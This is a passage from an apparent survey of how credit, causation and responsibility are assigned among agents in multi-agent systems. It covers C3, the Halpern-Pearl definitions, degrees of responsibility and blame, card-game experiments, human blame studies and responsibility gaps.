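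The gains were modest and uneven. On a test of 500 problems, four models scored between 1.0 and 2.2 points higher than with a shared reward. On a smaller test of competition problems, one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on the larger test, against 87.0% with the shared reward. The new method also used more computing than the shared reward, so the gains were not measured with the same amount of computing.

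Removing an agent measures the value of having that agent at all, not the value of what it wrote. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called C3 to measure the value of a single message. C3 returns to the point just before the message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. The message's credit is the average result that follows it minus the average result that follows the alternatives. COMA estimates nearly the same quantity, but with a critic's prediction instead of by running the alternatives. C3 works only if the log contains everything that could affect the later agents, including their memory and the responses of their tools.

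To test C3, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each, then compared the ranking with one based on 16 new continuations. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate rankings based on 16 continuations each. For a critic trained on the same runs, the correlation was only 0.29.

A two-agent team trained with C3 on mathematics problems solved 82.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a shared score and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. In this setting, answers were cut off at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. With a limit four times as long and a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.26 points on average and the critic by 1.17, so the size of C3's advantage may depend on the limit.

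C3 was less reliable for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Most of the decline came from the messages themselves, since the alternatives for the first message in the ten-agent chain led to almost equally good results, leaving very little credit to measure.

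## Deciding whether an agent's action caused a particular outcome

Shapley values and C3 average over many teams or many continuations. An investigator who wants to know why one change failed to ship needs an answer about that run alone. The simplest tool is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test works well for a shipped defect, where it counts both A's error and B's miss as causes. It fails when something else would have brought about the same outcome.

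### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a change now ships only if B and a second reviewer, R, both approve it. A makes an error, and both reviewers reject the change. If either had approved it, the other's rejection would still have stopped it. Neither rejection is therefore a but-for cause, although the two rejections are the only reason the change didn't ship. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

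In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) describe a real siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The bullets hit his brain, heart and liver. The post-mortem found that each wound could have killed him on its own, so by the but-for test, no marksman's shot caused the death. Lagnado and colleagues argue that what matters here is whether he died, not the exact details. They are responding to the suggestion that each shot passes the test if the outcome is described more finely, since without that shot he would not have died in exactly the same way.

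The test also fails in cases of *preemption*, where one agent acts first and a backup would have done the same. Suppose B reads every change, and R reads only what B approves. B rejects a faulty change that R would also have rejected. The change wouldn't have shipped even without B's rejection, so B's rejection is not a but-for cause. Yet B plainly stopped the change, since R never saw it.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

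The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. An action, or a set of actions, is an *actual cause* of an outcome in a particular run if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both occurred in the run.
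2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they had in the run and change the action, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the set of actions meets the first two conditions.

If X is the set of actions, x what the agents actually did, x′ an alternative, W the variables held fixed, w their values in the run and φ the outcome, then the second condition is

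[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

The arrows stand for interventions, ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur, and the noise terms keep their values from the run. If W is empty, the definition reduces to the ordinary but-for test, so any single action that passes that test is also a cause under this definition. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

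When B and R both reject a change, switching only B's rejection to an approval still doesn't let the defect ship, whatever we hold fixed. But if both reviewers approve, the defect ships. The cause is therefore the pair of rejections, and each rejection is *part of a cause*. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense.

When B reads first and R is only a backup, R rejects nothing in the actual run. If we hold that fact fixed and change B's rejection to an approval, the defect ships, so B's rejection is a cause by itself. R's being on duty is not part of a cause, because B's rejection stops the change whether or not R is there.

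The imagined run in this argument is odd, since R receives a faulty change and does nothing about it. Halpern justifies using it by saying that we credit B and not R because of what actually happened, so only facts from the actual run may be held fixed. The two earlier versions also allowed values that had not occurred, which led to strange results. Suppose one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and another man shoots a prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of the prisoner's death. The 2005 version fixed this but still had problems with votes. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, it doesn't count the two opposing voters as causes of the victory, but if the ballot also lists a third candidate, who receives no votes, it does. Under the 2015 version, they are not causes in either election.

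Halpern also applies the definition to a case in which one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause of the deaths depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Company that dumped 100 kg | Company that dumped 60 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Cause | Cause |
| 80 kg | Cause | Not a cause |
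| 50 kg | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

The middle row is awkward because, as Halpern notes, the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause too. Halpern suggests using a graded measure of responsibility or blame for this case instead.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose such a measure:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

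Here N is the smallest number of changes to the run that would make the outcome depend on the action. An action that is not a cause gets 0.

A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote could decide the result. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1,001–0, N is 500 and each voter's degree is 1/501.

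Chockler and Halpern built the measure on the 2001 definition, under which each of the 11 voters is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, any group of six voters is a cause of the 11–0 victory, and dividing 1 by the size of the group gives the same 1/6.

These degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of a total. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to about 1.8 in the 11–0 election. Shapley values would add up to 1 in both, giving each winning voter 1/6 in the first election and 1/11 in the second. Lagnado and colleagues point out that legal practice doesn't divide responsibility into shares either, since courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence just because others took part.

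Each of the three marksmen has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because his shot would have made a difference only if the other two had not fired. The barrister's decision to aim at the police has a degree of 1, because in a simple model of the siege nobody would have fired otherwise.

When B and R both reject a change, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. When R is only a backup, B's degree is 1, because R did nothing in the actual run and nothing else has to change to make B's rejection decisive. Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding hypothetical runs that contradict how the agents work. If we exclude the run where R receives the faulty change and lets it through, we have to take R off duty to make B's rejection decisive, and B's degree falls to 1/2.

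Engineers can use the same number to measure a system's redundancy. A safety check with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. If each of three checks has a degree of 1/3, any two can fail at once without changing the result. A high degree of responsibility can therefore reflect a badly designed system as much as the agent's action.

### When one agent responds to another

In most teams, later agents see what earlier agents have done. If we imagine an earlier agent acting differently but hold a later agent's action fixed, we can end up with a run that would never have happened, and the verdict on causation may depend on that run.

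In the usual example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the antidote caused the victim's survival, because the victim would die if we held the poison fixed and removed the antidote. This looks wrong, because without the antidote the assassin would not have added poison and the victim would have survived anyway.

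The same could happen in a software team. Suppose A skips testing only when B is on duty, and B catches the resulting error. Under the definition, B's catch prevented a defect, but if B had been away, A would have tested the code and there would have been no error to catch.

Halpern deals with the coffee case by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. An imagined run can support a causal claim only if it is at least as normal as the actual run. A run in which the assassin poisons unprotected coffee contradicts the story, so it doesn't count, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

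In their 2022 paper on actual causality, Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that these definitions ignore what each agent knew when it acted. In their model, each agent has an *information state*, which contains whatever its policy takes into account when it acts. They use two poisoning stories to derive two requirements for a definition of cause.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison the victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Undoing the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would use the second chance. By the but-for test, the cause is therefore the poisoning together with the later decision to leave the water alone. It is strange to list restraint as a cause of the death. The assassin held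 back only because the water was already poisoned, which would not be true if the first poisoning were undone.

They therefore require *counterfactual eligibility*, meaning that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined run that supports the claim. The decision at the second chance fails this requirement, so it becomes a *contingency*, a background condition that the analyst sets to test the cause.

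In the other story, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink is unprotected. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had gone in the wine. A security team that can protect only one of two servers is in the same position if the attacker can see which one it chose.

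Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard's choice by requiring *actual cause-witness minimality*, which means that no smaller subset of the cause and its contingency combined would be enough to change the outcome. Moving the poison to the water would have saved the victim by itself, so changing the bodyguard's choice is unnecessary.

Their definition meets both requirements and has two steps:

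1. Find a minimal set of actions that, if set differently, would have prevented the outcome.
2. Split the set. Actions whose agents would have been in the same information state are the cause, and the others are the contingency.

The table compares the verdicts in the three stories.

| Story | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chances to poison the water | The poisoning and the later restraint together | The poisoning | The poisoning |
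| Antidote in the water, poison in the wine | Poisoning the wine | Poisoning the wine, and also the choice of water for the antidote | Poisoning the wine |
| Coffee poisoned because of the antidote | No single action | The antidote | The antidote |

The last row shows that the new definition doesn't solve the coffee case. The victim dies only if the bodyguard withholds the antidote and the assassin still adds the poison. In that scenario, the bodyguard's information state would be the same, but the assassin's would differ because the assassin would not have seen an antidote. The definition therefore treats the antidote as the cause and the poison as the contingency. An investigator would still need a ranking of normality to reach the intuitive answer, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their definition can be extended with one.

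They also found a flaw in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once gets a degree of 1 for poisoning the water, but one who was determined to try again gets only 1/2, because the analyst has to change the second attempt as well. An agent could therefore reduce its own responsibility by adopting a policy under which it would make more mistakes. They fix this by not counting changes to the agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

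### Testing the definitions on a card game

To find out how often these problems arise, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two play, and all four players start with identical hands, numbered from 1 upwards. In every round a prize card turns up, all the players reveal a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The team with the most points wins the game. The researchers took 250 games that one team had failed to win, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards, and looked for the actions that caused this result.

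In one five-card game, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every player matched every prize, so the game ended 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. The first agent could have won the game for the team just by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of the 5, which would have left it with a stronger hand for the later rounds. The second agent's opening 5 was also a cause, but changing it would have altered the result only if some later action had changed too. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the first agent's degree of responsibility is 1 and the second's is 1/2. A measure that takes more of the 19 combinations into account, instead of only the most favourable one, gives the second agent more of the responsibility than the first.

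Violations of counterfactual eligibility and minimality were common. With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition treated two or more actions that failed counterfactual eligibility as parts of causes, and the but-for test did so for three or more. The modified definition usually identified 13 or more causes per game, and in most games at least four of them also failed minimality.

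When these violations were corrected, the largest change in responsibility, summed over the two agents, was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. These figures come from the worst-affected games, so they don't show the effect in a typical game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to violations of eligibility, but correcting violations of minimality changed its result in only one of the 250 games.

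The experiment also assumes the two requirements. It shows that the definitions often give different answers in an ordinary game and that these differences can greatly affect who gets blamed, but it can't show which definition is right.

### The cost of finding causes

An investigator who applies the modified definition may have to try many sets of variables to hold fixed, and each additional variable doubles the number of possible sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. Deciding this under the two earlier versions of the definition is harder still. Calculating a degree of responsibility also requires finding the smallest set of changes.

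Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, therefore look for approximate answers with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs. Along each branch, the search picks a moment in the run, then an agent, then an alternative action, and either stops or makes another change. The program replays the run with these changes and records how much responsibility each agent would be assigned based on the result. It spends more time on branches that resemble earlier successes and skips any set of changes that contains a smaller set already known to work, since the larger set can't be minimal.

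Tests of the method used three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, and considered at most four changed or fixed actions at a time. With ten cards per player, the method reached the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in every Euchre test and within 350,000 in every Spades test. An exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion steps for a single game of Euchre and 6.2 billion for one of Spades.

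The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers knew the right answers and could see when the program had reached them, but an investigator with a new case wouldn't know when to stop. A plain search through the same tree also reached the right answer long before it had tried everything. In the tests where Triantafyllou and Radanovic give figures, their method needed between 30% and about 80% fewer steps than this plain search.

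More computing doesn't help if the noise terms are unknown, as they usually are outside a simulation. For this case, the researchers drew ten sets of noise values consistent with the recorded game, calculated the degrees for each set and averaged them. In more than 75% of tests, every agent's estimate was within 0.25 of the correct degree, which is a large margin on a scale from 0 to 1. For many games, even an unlimited search would not have recovered the exact degrees.

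### Choosing the variables and deciding what is normal

Even with unlimited computing power and known noise, the answer depends on which variables the model contains. When B and R both reject a change, each rejection is only part of a cause. Now suppose we add variables for whether the change was blocked by B alone, by R alone or by both. In the actual run, "R alone" is false because both reviewers rejected the change. If we hold it at false and let B approve the change, the defect ships in the model. B's rejection is now a cause by itself, and by the same argument so is R's.

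An investigator can even credit one reviewer and not the other when both did exactly the same thing. Suppose the model contains only the "R alone" variable, and a change fails if B rejects it or if "R alone" is true. B's rejection is still a cause, but R's is no longer part of one.

Halpern discusses the same effect in a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start, and considers it an advantage. He argues that a modeller who includes a variable for how the fire started cares how it started, so the answer should reflect this. This argument works when everyone agrees on the question beforehand, but it is less helpful when B and R both want the credit, because they would then disagree about the variables too. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave less room for such choices, since only the agents' actions can be causes or contingencies in their framework.

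Rankings of normality raise a similar worry. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) introduced them because the equations alone did not always match people's intuitions about causes. In one example, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as usual. If the model has a separate variable for each track, we can hold "did not take the left track" fixed and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival. A ranking of normality avoids this conclusion, because a train normally follows the track that the switch selects.

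It is less clear who should decide what is normal when a court or a company has to assign fault. For software agents, an obvious candidate is to treat any run as abnormal if an agent acts against its own policy. That gives the right answer for the poisoned coffee. But in the story of the water and the wine, the victim survives only in runs where the assassin acts against policy. Excluding those runs would mean nobody caused the death, not even the assassin. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this case to argue that appealing to normality can't fix a faulty definition.

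The philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues, whom Lagnado and colleagues cite, object more broadly that researchers keep complicating their definitions to handle each new counterexample, while relying on intuitions about only a tiny fraction of the possible causal structures. Adding a few variables to a simple case can create new problems and make rival definitions disagree. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, and aims only to show that one is useful. Lagnado and colleagues think there may never be a single satisfactory definition.

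### How people judge causes in groups

Since these definitions rely heavily on intuition, it matters whether people's judgements follow them. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 83 students about a team of four cooks on a television show. Two cooks each made a starter, one made the main course and one made the dessert. The team succeeded only if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter were good. The students rated how much they blamed one of the starter cooks for the team's failure.

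| What happened | Starter cook's degree of responsibility | Average blame (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| All four dishes failed | 1/3 | 5.55 |
| Only the other starter succeeded | 1/4 | 4.46 |
| Only the main course succeeded | 1/2 | 5.43 |

The students blamed the starter cook less when the other starter was good, as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. If they had simply divided blame among everyone who had failed, the cook would have received the same amount in the last two rows, since three cooks failed in both. The measure also predicts more blame when the main course succeeded, but blame didn't rise. In a second experiment, with a computer game of the same structure, blame did rise when the player's success would have been enough for the team to win, from 5.75 to 6.95 out of 10.

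When everyone failed, participants also blamed the cooks of the main course and the dessert more than the starter cooks, although all four had the same degree of responsibility. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting the different ways in which a person could have become decisive. If these ways require n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_k changes, they replace N with

N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_k)

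A third experiment tested the formula with a team that needed a success from player D and also from either player C or both of two others. If all four fail, D would have been decisive had C succeeded (one change) or had both of the others succeeded (two changes), which gives N = 2/3 and a degree of 0.6. C would have been decisive only if D had succeeded (one change), which gives a degree of 0.5. As the formula predicts, the 40 participants blamed D more, at 19.25 out of 20 compared with 15.35 for C.

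Lagnado and colleagues found a larger departure from the measure in a 2013 experiment that compared teams that needed only one success with teams that needed everyone to succeed. If all four players fail in a team that needed one success, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because each could have won the game alone. If all four fail in a team that needed everyone to succeed, each has a degree of only 1/4. The 40 participants nevertheless held a player more responsible in the team that needed everyone.

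Lagnado and colleagues explain this with *criticality*, or how important a person seems to the result before anyone acts. A player whose success is essential seems more critical than one whom several others could replace. When teams had the same structure, so that criticality did not vary, participants still held a player more responsible if that player's performance had decided the result. People therefore seem to consider both a player's criticality and the effect of their actual performance, and Chockler and Halpern's measure captures only the second.

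People also blame someone more for performing worse, even when the difference doesn't affect the outcome. In an earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues review, teams estimated the number of triangles in a picture, and one rule allowed each player an error of at most 2. Players who were wrong by 4 received more blame than players who were wrong by 3, although either error was enough to lose the game.

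People's judgements of cause can also differ from the result of the but-for test. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants read about two agents whose actions led to a victim's death. They estimated the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 14.8% without one agent and 22.6% without the other. The agent with the 14.8% estimate therefore seemed more necessary for the death, but participants tended to see the other as more of a cause and more to blame.

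Most of these experiments used simple games in which outside observers knew the rules and every player's result. *Plural Causes* notes that responsibility for bad outcomes has been studied relatively little, and its own results for losing rounds were unexpected. An investigator who reports a degree of responsibility of 1/4 should explain how they calculated it, because readers may take the number to measure how essential the agent's role was or how badly the agent performed.

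## When causing an outcome makes an agent responsible for it

If agent A writes an error that no reviewer could have found and agent B approves the change, B's approval is a cause of the defect, but few people would hold B responsible for it. Most accounts of responsibility therefore add conditions about what the agent could have done, what it could have known, and sometimes what other agents did afterwards.

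### What responsibility requires beyond cause

The most common condition is that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt named this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. In his counterexample, a man decides on his own to do something, unaware that somebody is ready to force him if he hesitates. He couldn't have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. Many computer scientists keep the principle anyway. For example, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) holds a person responsible only if the person can plan and act intentionally, contributed causally to the outcome, and could have acted differently.

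A meets this condition if more care would have prevented the error. Even if A errs in 20% of changes however hard it tries, it might have avoided the defect by running a test. B easily meets the condition because it can always reject a change.

B's case shows why accounts of responsibility also include a condition about what the agent knew. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), Bob draws one of two straws from Alice's hand. One straw would have given him the result he wanted, but he couldn't tell which, so it makes little sense to blame him for drawing the other. B is in the same position if the error is undetectable and B's task is to block bad changes and let good ones through. B could have rejected this change but had no way of knowing it was bad.

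In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a later act by someone else usually breaks the link between an agent and the harm if that act was free, deliberate and informed. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) mention a prison guard who loads a gun and a second guard who shoots an inmate with it. They treat both actions as causes of the death, but under Hart and Honoré's condition the second guard's choice could relieve the first guard of responsibility.

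B's approval relieves A of responsibility only if B noticed the error and released the change anyway, because an honest oversight is not a deliberate choice to cause harm. If B is a language model, its approval may never relieve A, since Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can choose to act otherwise. Even a deliberate choice by a later agent does not always relieve the earlier one. A decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked may still be responsible for a burglary, because locking the door was meant to prevent one.

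Some accounts hold agents responsible for doing nothing. Suppose B never opens the change and a timer releases it. Karimian and colleagues count inaction as a choice that can make an agent responsible, though not as an actual cause. For example, a doctor can be responsible when a patient dies because the doctor stayed away.

### Being able to prevent an outcome in a group

When several agents act, "could have done otherwise" can mean either that an agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, or that it could have done so only if the others acted in a certain way.

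In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) use the stronger meaning. In their example, three factories each stand between a different pair of three lakes, and each must dump its waste in one of its two lakes. Two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. If all three factories choose at once, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, because the other two might pick the same lake. So none of them is responsible if fish die.

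If the three factories choose in turn, the third can sometimes save all the fish, and is responsible if it doesn't. In other cases, the second factory's choice leaves the third with only options that kill fish. Nobody is responsible then, because the second factory couldn't have guaranteed a good result either. Responsibility therefore depends on the order of moves as well as on what each factory does.

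Baier and colleagues distinguish three kinds of responsibility, each of which can belong to a group as well as to one agent.

- *Forward responsibility* concerns the game as a whole. A group has it if its members could guarantee from the start that the outcome won't happen, and no smaller part of the group could.
- *Strategic backward responsibility* concerns one run. A group has it if, at some point in that run, its members could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome given what they knew, and no smaller part of the group could.
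- *Causal backward responsibility* also concerns one run, but holds the other agents' strategies fixed. A group has it if a different strategy would have avoided the outcome, whether or not its members knew this, and again no smaller part would do.

The main example is a coin game for three players. Player 1 chooses between a blind round and an open round. In the blind round, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In the open round, a coin toss replaces player 2's choice, and player 3 sees the result before choosing. The outcome to avoid is a mismatch. The shares in the table are Shapley values.

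| Kind of responsibility | Responsible groups | Shares of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 with 3, and 2 with 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in the blind round | 1 with 3, and 2 with 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in the open round | 3 alone | 0, 0, 1 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in the blind round | Each player alone | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the blind round, player 3 could have avoided the mismatch by choosing the other side, but didn't know this. Player 3 is therefore causally responsible alone, but strategically responsible only together with another player. The last row assumes that player 3 would have matched the coin in the open round. This makes player 1 causally responsible too, since choosing the open round would have avoided the mismatch.

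Baier and colleagues prove that, as long as no player forgets its own past observations and moves, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every run that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group does. An investigator can therefore work out from the rules, before anything has gone wrong, which groups will always contain someone to hold responsible.

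Responsibility in a particular run can also depend on how agents would have responded to one another. Suppose three people are injured in an accident and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to save one victim. Only the first helps. If the other three would not have helped whatever happened, each has a causal share of 1/3. If the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third's share rises to 2/3, because a decision by the third to help would have saved both remaining victims.

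### From causes to strategies

Baier and colleagues prove that causal responsibility in this sense is the same as being a but-for cause. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani extend the link to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025). They turn a causal model into a *causal concurrent game*, in which each agent's variable becomes its move and agents move in causal order.

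Their theorem concerns a group's actions and a set of facts that the analyst holds fixed. The actions are a cause of the outcome if and only if, in the game with those facts fixed, the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while all the other agents follow their equations. For but-for causes, the analyst doesn't need to hold anything fixed.

In the paper's example, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. A detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The signal is a but-for cause of the safe result, because without it the assistant and the driver would both have kept going. If the assistant might have braked without a signal, the detector couldn't have guaranteed a collision by staying silent. The theorem therefore links causes to the weaker kind of ability, which depends on the other agents following the fixed policies that the model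 prescribes.

The step from strategy to cause also requires that the group have no unnecessary members, but the published proof omits this check. The detector and the assistant together could have produced a collision, but their actions are not jointly a cause of the safe result, because changing either one alone would have been enough to produce a collision.

### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

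In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) distinguish three ways an agent can be causally responsible for an outcome that was not inevitable. An agent is *actively* responsible if its actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did. It is *passively* responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given how the others acted. It is *contributively* responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions together guaranteed the outcome but would not have done so without that agent's actions. Mu and Oren (2026) build on this distinction in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*.

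Parker and colleagues compare these on a plan in which three people push a car off a cliff, although two would be enough.

| Kind of responsibility | Who has it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nobody | One person's push can't move the car |
| Passive | Nobody | The other two would have succeeded anyway |
| Contributive | All three | Any two are enough, but one is not |

When agent A writes an error and agent B approves it, both are passively and contributively responsible for the defect. Neither is actively responsible, because the other could have prevented the defect.

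Parker and colleagues prove that every outcome that was not inevitable has at least one contributively responsible agent. If the agents' actual choices are fixed one at a time, the outcome goes from avoidable to certain, so one agent's choice must make it certain. That agent is contributively responsible.

Contributive responsibility requires little foresight. The agent only needs to have considered the outcome possible, and in this model that holds for every outcome that occurs. Parker and colleagues say it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

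Mu and Oren include probabilities and propose three measures of how responsible an agent is. The first is based on the proportion of possible histories that count towards the agent's responsibility. The second weights these histories by how likely they are, and the third uses entropy, which reflects how quickly the number of these histories grows over time. The measures gave different results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player cooperated 75% of the time, so an investigator who reports one of them has to justify the choice.

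*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses probabilities to account for differences in agents' abilities. In its example, two driverless cars reach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. The first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop if it had braked, and the second a 60% chance.

| Cars that do not brake | Chance of a crash |
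|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.60 |
| Second only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value averages over both orders, giving the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because braking could not have removed that risk. Both cars did the same thing, but the first is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work.

By this measure, worse brakes reduce a car's responsibility. If the first car had also had a 60% chance of failing to stop, its share would have fallen to 0.32. An investigator should therefore also ask who chose the brakes, a decision this model leaves out.

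### Blame and what the agents knew

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from *blame*, which depends on what the agent believed before it acted. An agent's blame is its expected degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible:

blame = Σ_k Pr(k) · r(k)

Here Pr(k) is the probability the agent gave to situation k, and r(k) is the degree of responsibility its action would have in that situation.

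Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and he dies. Only one of them has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his bullet was live, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If B approves a change without opening it, knowing that A makes errors in 20% of changes, B's blame for a defect is 0.2, whether or not the change turns out to contain an error. If B knew that A had skipped testing, and thought an error was as likely as not, B's blame would be 0.5.

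A reviewer could therefore reduce its blame by knowing as little as possible about A's work. Chockler and Halpern respond that one can assess blame using the beliefs an agent should have had. For example, a court might judge a doctor who never read about a drug's side effects as if the doctor had.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) extends blame to groups. A group's blame depends on how much its members could have reduced the expected chance of the outcome by acting differently, and on how burdensome it would have been for them to coordinate. The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide the blame among individuals.

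Suppose three engineers decide by majority vote whether to release a product they know will fail, and all three vote to release it. No single engineer could have stopped the release by switching sides, but any two could have. If coordinating takes no effort, each engineer's blame is 1/3. If they had no practical way to talk to each other, the group's blame is lower, and so is each engineer's.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

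The engineers' vote also illustrates an argument that a group can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person could have prevented it.
2. Some groups make decisions in a way that leaves no member able to prevent the outcome.
3. Only individuals can be responsible, not groups.

The result is a *responsibility void*, or *responsibility gap*. Whether the engineers' vote is an example depends on what "could have prevented it" means.

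| Test | After a 3–0 vote | After a 2–1 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Could have prevented the release whatever the others did | Nobody | Nobody |
| Could have prevented the release given the others' votes | Nobody | Both engineers in the majority |
| Contributed to the release | All three | Both engineers in the majority |

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes the related *problem of many hands*, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Many teams contribute to a piece of software, often using components from other companies, so it can be hard to find out whose decision led to a failure. Better records may solve that problem, but they won't fill a responsibility void like the one after the 3–0 vote, where everyone already knows exactly who did what.

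Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reply by weakening the first premise. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they require only that a person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, even if the person could not have prevented it. Each engineer could have voted no, so all three are responsible for the release, even though a single no would have changed nothing. This seems right for people who knowingly voted for a failure, but less convincing for someone whose only alternative was a protest that would have harmed them and achieved nothing.

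Braham and van Hees later found that their approach has a drawback. Their 2018 proof, cited by Naumov and Tao, shows that if a committee votes separately on several criteria and has neither voids nor *fragmentation*, it must be a dictatorship. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different parts of a decision. For example, one majority might find a product safe and a different majority might find it useful, so it goes on sale even though most members opposed selling it.

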